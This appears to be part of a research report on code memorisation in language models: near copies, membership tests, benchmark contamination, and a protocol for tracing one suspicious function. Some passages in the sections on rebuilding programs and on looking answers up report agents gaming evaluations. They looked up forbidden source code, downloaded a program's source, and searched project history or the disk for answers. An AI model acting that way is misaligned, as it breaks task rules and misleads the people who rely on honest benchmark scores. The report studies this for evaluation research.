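1. Insert an artificial 100-token passage and several altered copies into a training set, and continue a model's training on it.
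2. Measure how well a membership test distinguishes such passages from similar ones that were left out.
3. Repeat the training with different numbers of exact copies, and find the number that gives the same result.
4. Divide this number by the number of altered copies.

If ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy is worth 0.6 of an exact copy. The table gives these values for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

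| Change to the copy | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.70 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
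| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The other three models gave similar results, with values of at least 0.60 for ten replaced tokens and 0.13 for fifty. Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. A copy with 15 tokens replaced by random ones, which garbles the meaning, had a value of 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases. Among the paraphrases, those that kept the most of the original wording had the highest values.

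Suppose a tester deletes the only exact copy of a function but misses nine edited copies, each equivalent to 0.65 of an exact copy. Together these are equivalent to 5.85 exact copies, so on the illustrative curve, a model trained on them would still have about a 98% chance of reproducing the function.

Near copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama and searched 5% of the collection for variants. They estimate that the average sequence also has about 4,000 near copies within 14 edits, and more than 25,000 within 50 edits. A common rule is to delete every copy that shares 50 consecutive tokens with the sequence, but this would still leave about 2,500 near copies within 20 edits. These sequences were chosen for being very common, but rarer ones have near copies too. In a study of the Pile, Shilov and colleagues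 found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences had a near copy that differed by at most four tokens.

The exact values may not carry over to code. The experiments used artificial prose and further trained existing models, and the replacements differed from copy to copy. A programmer who renames a variable makes the same replacement throughout the file, which keeps the structure intact and could make the copy contribute either more or less to memorisation.

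### Copies of the logic

The experiments on functional memorisation suggest that a model can also learn from code with the same logic but different wording. Meeus and colleagues searched OLMo 3's midtraining data for two kinds of near duplicate of each function they had tested. Textual duplicates shared many five-token sequences with the function. Semantic duplicates shared fewer, but the lists of numbers that a separate model used to represent them were very close to the function's. The table gives the average counts for Python and the larger model.

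| What the model wrote | Textual duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text as the training function | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| Different text with the same behaviour | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

When the researchers considered both counts together, textual duplicates better predicted matching text and semantic duplicates better predicted matching behaviour in all five programming languages. This need not conflict with the finding that memorisation depends mainly on shared wording, because Shilov and colleagues measured how well a model predicts a particular text, while Meeus and colleagues measured what the generated code does.

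Semantic duplicates do not necessarily cause functional memorisation, though. Logic that appears in 80 other functions is probably common and easy to work out. The groups in the table also include functions that the reference model could write before midtraining, so they mix recall with generalisation. To separate the two, researchers could remove the semantic duplicates from the midtraining data and retrain the model.

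Generalisation is not a plausible explanation for the sales commission function with the Bulgarian cities. Its closest semantic duplicates implement similar logic in various ways, as one would expect if many people had solved the same exercise. The model could have learned the cities and the sales thresholds from any of these duplicates, so deleting the one file the researchers tested would probably change nothing.

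### What copies do to the other tests

Duplicates cause similar problems for influence estimates. Identical files have identical gradients, so an influence function gives them all the same score and cannot show which one the model learned from. Each score may also be small. On the illustrative curve, removing one of ten copies lowers the probability of reproducing the function by 0.001. Adding up this effect over ten copies gives 0.01, but removing them all together lowers the probability by 0.999. In a ranking of single files, a heavily copied function can therefore appear to come from many weak influences, as one would also expect with generalisation.

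Membership inference is harder when code has been copied, because copies make non-members look like members. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, the OUT models' average loss on the odd function was 1.20, so a loss of 1.00 was good evidence of membership. If the OUT models had trained on nine forks of the same project, their average might be 1.01, and the ratio would fall from 7.4 to about 1.0. A test that uses only the target model would flag the file in either case. Duan and colleagues found heavy overlap between GitHub non-members and the training data, which suggests that the problem is widespread.

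Duplicated training code is easier to extract from a model but harder to attribute to one source. In the conformal test, memorised copies among the controls also raise the threshold and hide real recall.

### Choosing what to remove

A tester can remove a single file, all copies of its text, or everything that expresses the same logic, and each removal tests something different.

| What the tester removes | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
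|---|---|---|
| One file | Did the model need this particular file? | The answer is usually no if other copies exist |
| The file and all its copies | Could the model have written this code without training on any version of it? | Someone has to decide how different a copy may be |
| All code with the same logic | Could the model have worked out the logic without an example? | The model also loses much of what it would need to generalise |

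Removing one file is the right test for an owner who wants to know what a deletion request would achieve. Researchers on machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data, treat retraining without the data as the ideal result. Liu and colleagues point out that even retraining may not stop a model from producing the deleted text. If a project has 40 forks, a developer can fully honour one owner's request and still have a model that writes the owner's code, because the forks contain copies of it.

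Removing all copies comes closest to separating recall from generalisation. If the odd function exists in 40 forks, models trained without any of them should be unable to write it. Models trained without any copy of the textbook's prime test would probably still write the same eleven lines, because they would have learned to test for primes from other code.

The result of removing the logic itself is much harder to interpret. A model that has never trained on a prime test may fail to write one, but so might a programmer who had never come across the idea, so the failure doesn't show that a model trained on prime tests is reciting them. The test is more informative when the logic contains facts that nobody could derive. For the commission function, the tester could remove every file that combines the three cities with the same sales thresholds, however the code is written. Searching for these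 details would find rewritten solutions that comparing text would miss, although it could still miss a file that stores the thresholds in a different form.

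## Frontier models: what can be tested from outside

Testing the effect of removing a file and all its copies requires access to the training data and the means to train another model. Users of leading commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini have neither. They send a prompt and receive text, so they cannot run most tests that separate recall from generalisation.

### What an outsider lacks

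| Missing | Tests this rules out | Rough substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Counting copies, confirming membership, ranking files by influence | Searching public code for copies |
| Token probabilities | Loss, Min-K% and similar membership scores; probabilistic extraction | Sampling many times and counting matches |
| Saved checkpoints | Comparing a model before and after a stage of training | Comparing released versions with different cutoffs |
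| The ability to retrain | Counterfactual memorisation, the likelihood-ratio attack | Experiments on small open models |

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) sets aside likelihood-based tests of commercial models for this reason. Outsiders can sample outputs instead, but this detects only the strongest recall. If 1,000 samples contain no match, a tester can be 95% confident only that the generation probability is below about 0.3%. In Cooper and colleagues' trial on Wikipedia, a probability of 0.0000089 was enough to show memorisation of a 50-token passage. An outsider would need about 340,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing such a passage at least once.

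An older version of the same model can serve as a crude reference model. If a function first appeared online in 2025, a version with a 2024 cutoff cannot have trained on it. The newer version may reproduce the function more often because it is better at programming, so the tester should also test both versions on functions written after both cutoffs.

The developer of a closed model could test much more than outsiders can. It could count the copies in its training data, read token probabilities, and compare checkpoints from before and after a stage of training. Before the next training run, it could also hold out whole groups of duplicates at random. This would give it non-members from the same period as the members, which outsiders almost never have. Retraining a frontier model without one function, to test whether the original model recalled it, would cost far too much. A smaller model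 trained without the function would be an imperfect guide, because larger models recall more.

### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train the model in further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations and solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

Chat training teaches a model to answer requests instead of continuing documents. Given the first half of a file, a chat model may explain or improve the code, even if it could have recited the second half before chat training. The ability to recite code can survive later training, as Salerno and colleagues' results on StarCoder2 suggested, and further fine-tuning can restore it. A failed extraction from a chat model is therefore weak evidence that the model never memorised the code.

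Chat models also reproduce existing text when given ordinary requests. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* reports that for tasks such as writing a letter or a tutorial, up to 15% of the output overlapped with snippets from the internet. Text that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped far less, so stock phrases alone probably don't explain the models' rate.

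Reinforcement learning on code gives a model tasks and tests rather than text to predict. The model writes its own solutions, so it could practise on a benchmark problem hundreds of times without the published solution ever appearing in its training data. A membership test on that solution would correctly come out negative, but the model's score on the problem would still be a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

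It can also hide earlier contamination (the presence of benchmark material in training data). In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers to half the questions in six benchmarks, mainly of maths and science, together with other data. It scored 47.2% on average, compared with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned only on the other data. At this point, a version of the likelihood-ratio attack distinguished the questions used in training from the rest with an AUC of 0.89.

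The researchers then gave both models a short period of reinforcement learning on clean questions. Detection became less accurate across the benchmarks, but the contaminated model still scored 45.6%, against 40.5% for the clean one. Wang and colleagues trace the drop in detection accuracy to a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. When they contaminated finished reasoning models as a last training step, most detection methods did little better than guessing, partly because the models also became more confident on similar questions they had not trained on. They did not test code or frontier-sized models, but their results are a good reason to distrust a negative membership test on a model with extensive later training.

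Additional pretraining on fresh data can also weaken the effect of contamination, as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports for small models whose pretraining data contained copies of a maths benchmark's test set. Fine-tuning these models on the benchmark's training set raised scores where contamination was light and lowered them where it was heavy.

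In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero and Gu (2025) found that open models readily reproduce data from these later stages, including both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They compared texts by meaning, using numerical representations from another model, because matching strings would miss many similarities. A base model they trained on the extracted data recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. Comparing code by meaning would need controls, because shared behaviour is poor evidence of copying. Barbero and Gu also point out that a model trained on another model's output trains indirectly on that model's data. A model could therefore learn a function without training on any human-written copy of it.

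### Rebuilding whole programs

Some recent benchmarks ask models to rebuild an entire program. Success does not rule out recall, because the programs are usually public and a model may have trained on their source code. Reciting thousands of lines without an error would be extremely difficult, but the model could recall the parts that matter without reciting the whole.

*MirrorCode*, developed by the research group Epoch AI with the AI evaluator METR, gives a model 25 programs to reimplement, including Unix utilities, interpreters and compression tools. The model can run the original program and gets documentation and example tests, but it cannot read the program's code or use the internet. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output is identical to the original's on every test. On average, Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests from the model.

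Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks for the task. In early results reported in The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the same model led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs.

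Epoch AI also screened the programs for memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs for which the screen found no evidence of memorisation, and failed to rebuild others for which it did. Epoch AI infers that memorisation did not dominate the results, but accepts that it may have contributed.

How much the successes show depends on what the screen can detect. A screen for word-for-word output would miss functional recall, which in Meeus and colleagues' experiments usually left no close textual match. It would also miss what *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls soft contamination, where the training data contain a test item's meaning in different words. For example, programmers have rewritten many Unix utilities in other languages, and a model could learn a utility's corner cases from these versions without being able to reproduce a line of the original.

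The failures are weaker evidence, because program size may explain them. If widely copied programs are both more likely to be memorised and larger, models may fail on them despite some help from recall. These invented results for 25 programs illustrate the problem:

| Program size | Rebuilt, with evidence of memorisation | Rebuilt, without such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 of 2 (100%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
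| Large | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| All | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |

Memorised programs have a higher success rate than other programs in both size groups, but a lower rate overall, because most of them are large and large programs succeed less often. Comparing programs of similar size would keep size from distorting the result.

Fame is harder to account for. In the *Ruby & Rails LLM scorecard*, a small study by the software consultancy Evil Martians, word-for-word recall correlated with the number of independent copies of the code (0.70 across 15 repositories) but not with GitHub stars, a common measure of popularity. Matching programs by stars might therefore fail to match them by how often their code occurs in training data.

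A modest version of Epoch AI's conclusion is still plausible. Its leaderboard requires models to write each program in two languages, generally Go and the much rarer Ada, so a model would often have to translate whatever it recalled. But the benchmark does not measure how often models would succeed if they had never trained on the programs. Epoch AI keeps three targets private, which makes it harder for developers to train on those tasks, but models may still have trained on the programs' code if it is public.

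Unpublished programs of similar size and purpose would be better controls. A tester could also alter the original program, for example by changing its default date format or an error message. A model that relied on observation would copy the change, while one that relied on recall would tend to reproduce the original behaviour.

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. They removed the source code and version history, blocked internet access, and let models run the original program but not read it. None of the nine models they tested passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. GPT 5.5 solved a first task a week after the benchmark's launch, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026).

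In one experiment, the models had to use a different programming language from the original, which should make recited code useless. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved, and the other models' scores hardly changed. The rule also pushed models towards Python, which may suit some of them better, so the changes in score don't measure recall alone.

The finished programs show that the models did not reproduce whole repositories, although they may have recalled individual algorithms or file formats. Solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and were spread over three files instead of 15.

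Press (2026), a co-author of *ProgramBench*, argued that initial scores near zero show that models do not memorise the answers. The scores are good evidence against complete recitation, but a typical program has 770 tests and failing one of them fails the task, so a model could recall a great deal and still score zero. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that the tasks cannot be solved as set, in which case the low scores would be weak evidence about recall.

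Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a new set of 50 tasks on the same principle. Vetto accepts that models may have trained on the programs, but argues that this does not ensure they can retrieve the code. It compares the problem to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer when asked what B is. Similarly, a model trained on a program's source may be unable to recall the code when given the program's behaviour.

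Vetto's argument that exposure might not help is plausible, because extraction also depends heavily on the prompt. But rebuilding tasks provide strong cues. A program can typically be identified from its help text alone, and in an early trial of ProgramBench that allowed internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 identified one and downloaded its source. A model that can name a program may also recall how it works. Only a comparison with unpublished programs could show how much exposure helps.

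### The evidence on SWE-bench Verified

Researchers have more direct evidence of recall for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 popular Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code, and hidden tests check its fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

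Tests that require an arbitrary name not given in the task can reveal recall, because such a name is as hard to derive as an unusual constant. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included a note that the Django web framework had added it around version 4.1. The model had apparently recalled the name from material about the release, but it may still have derived the code.

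OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models over up to 15 turns to see what they could recall about each task. In the strongest published example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identifier, a project name and a number, and reproduced details of the bug report and the exact code change. A model could not derive these from the identifier.

The other two examples are less clear. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-condition check, but its prompt included part of the bug report, and a programmer who knew Django might have guessed much of the fix from that. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, along with the lines below it. This is strong evidence of recall, but the official fix deleted those lines, so the model may have learned them from the project's earlier code without training on the fix.

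Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% in June, which means it failed 25 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit found about 82 seriously flawed tasks, so the model must have passed at least about 57 of them. It may have recalled details of the fixes or guessed the projects' conventions well, or some of the tasks may have been more solvable than the reviewers believed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination there. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

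Liang and colleagues tested earlier models with comparison sets. They gave each model a bug report and the project's name, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3, excluding reports that mentioned file paths or import statements.

| Source of the tasks | Correct file named |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% |
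| More recent bugs in the same projects | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 47% |

Liang and colleagues take the drops as evidence that models memorised both particular tasks and the benchmark's projects. The evidence that they memorised particular tasks is weak. The gap between Verified and other SWE-bench tasks is only about 1.5 standard errors for o3, and four of the ten models did no better on Verified. Newer bugs may also involve files that did not exist when the models were trained. A programmer who knows Django can often name the right file without having read the fix, so the test mainly measures familiarity with a project.

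In another test, the researchers removed the functions that the official fix changed and asked models to rewrite them. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in its answers matched the official versions on Verified, compared with 18.2% for newer bugs in the same projects. When given the code just before each changed snippet, the same model completed at least one snippet exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks. This figure has no comparison set, and one easy line may count as a match.

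In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects but kept the bugs the same. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote code near the bug. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of the original Verified tasks but only 35.6% of the disguised ones. Renaming usually had the largest effect, and rewording the reports had little or none.

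Unfamiliar names could make any project harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues also disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise. This is the right kind of control, but the sample is small. A proportional drop as large as the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which could easily go undetected.

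In one Django example, an agent took 37 actions to reach its fix with the original names in the code and 217 with disguised names. It solved the problem with the same fix both times. The difference in actions suggests that familiar names helped it find the right place in the code.

### Recall or looking the answer up

A coding agent can also reproduce a public file exactly by finding it during the task, even if the model never trained on that file. Some agents on SWE-bench retrieved fixes from later versions in the project's own history, until the maintainers closed the loophole in October 2025.

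When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access on ProgramBench, panels of AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for three of them, mostly because the models had looked up source code, which the rules forbade. The judges often disagreed, partly because it was unclear whether a model was allowed to read the source of other libraries already stored on the machine.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested agents on unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, especially on the hardest problems, looking in places such as the project's history or elsewhere on the disk. Gui attributes this to reinforcement learning in environments that did leak answers. The agent's record of commands is therefore as important as its final code to anyone investigating a match.

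### A protocol for one suspicious function

Suppose a commercial coding assistant writes the thirty-line function with the odd constants, and its owner wants to know why. The second half of the function contains six arbitrary four-digit constants. The owner could proceed as follows:

1. **Rule out lookup.** Save the prompt, the output and the model version. Repeat the request in new sessions with web search, file access and memory turned off, and without the function in an open file.
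2. **Search for copies.** Search public code for the constants, the comment and the same logic under other names. Record each copy's date and any differences.
3. **Choose the score and the controls.** Decide in advance to count how many of the six constants the model reproduces. As controls, use 50 unpublished functions of similar length and purpose, each with six equally arbitrary constants.
4. **Vary the prompt.** Take 100 samples with each of three prompts: the original first half, the same half with renamed variables, and a description of the task in new words. Leave the constants out of all three, and prompt for the controls in the same ways.
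5. **Alter the specification.** Ask for the same function, but specify a new value for one constant. Check whether the old value comes back. Someone else should confirm that the new request is clear, much as an AI judge checks the rewritten tasks in *Memorize or Generalize?* (2025).

The owner noticed the function because the model wrote it, so comparing it with the controls cannot give a valid p-value. The controls can still show whether the model ever produces arbitrary constants that it could not have learned. The table lists which of four explanations each result would rule out: recall of one file, recall of widely repeated code, assembly from near copies, and independent derivation.

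| Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The match appears only when the assistant has web or file access | None of the four, but lookup is the likeliest cause |
| The search finds one copy and no near copies | Repeated code and assembly, if the search covered nearly everything the model trained on |
| The search finds many copies older than the cutoff | Recall of one file, if several of these copies were in the training data |
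| The six constants return, but the controls' constants never do | Derivation of the constants |
| The model completes the controls as often as the function | None; derivation could explain the match |
| The constants return only after the original first half | None, but the recall appears tied to the wording |
| The old constant returns although the prompt specifies another | Derivation of that constant |
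| The model follows the altered specification | None; it may have recalled the function and adapted it |
| The function never returns | None; the recall may be too weak for 100 samples to detect |

In a hypothetical test, all six constants appear in 41 of 100 samples when the prompt is the original first half, in 17 when its variables are renamed, and in none when the prompt is the new description. No control sample contains more than one correct constant. When the owner specifies a new value for one constant, the old value still appears in 30 of 100 samples. The search finds nine identical forks and two edited copies, all older than the model's cutoff.

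These results show that the model did not derive the constants, though it may have derived the loops around them. If the forks were in the training data, the results also rule out recall that depended on a single file. The owner cannot tell whether the model recalled the repeated text or assembled its output from the edited copies, or which fork it learned from. A typo that occurs in only one fork would help if the model reproduced it.
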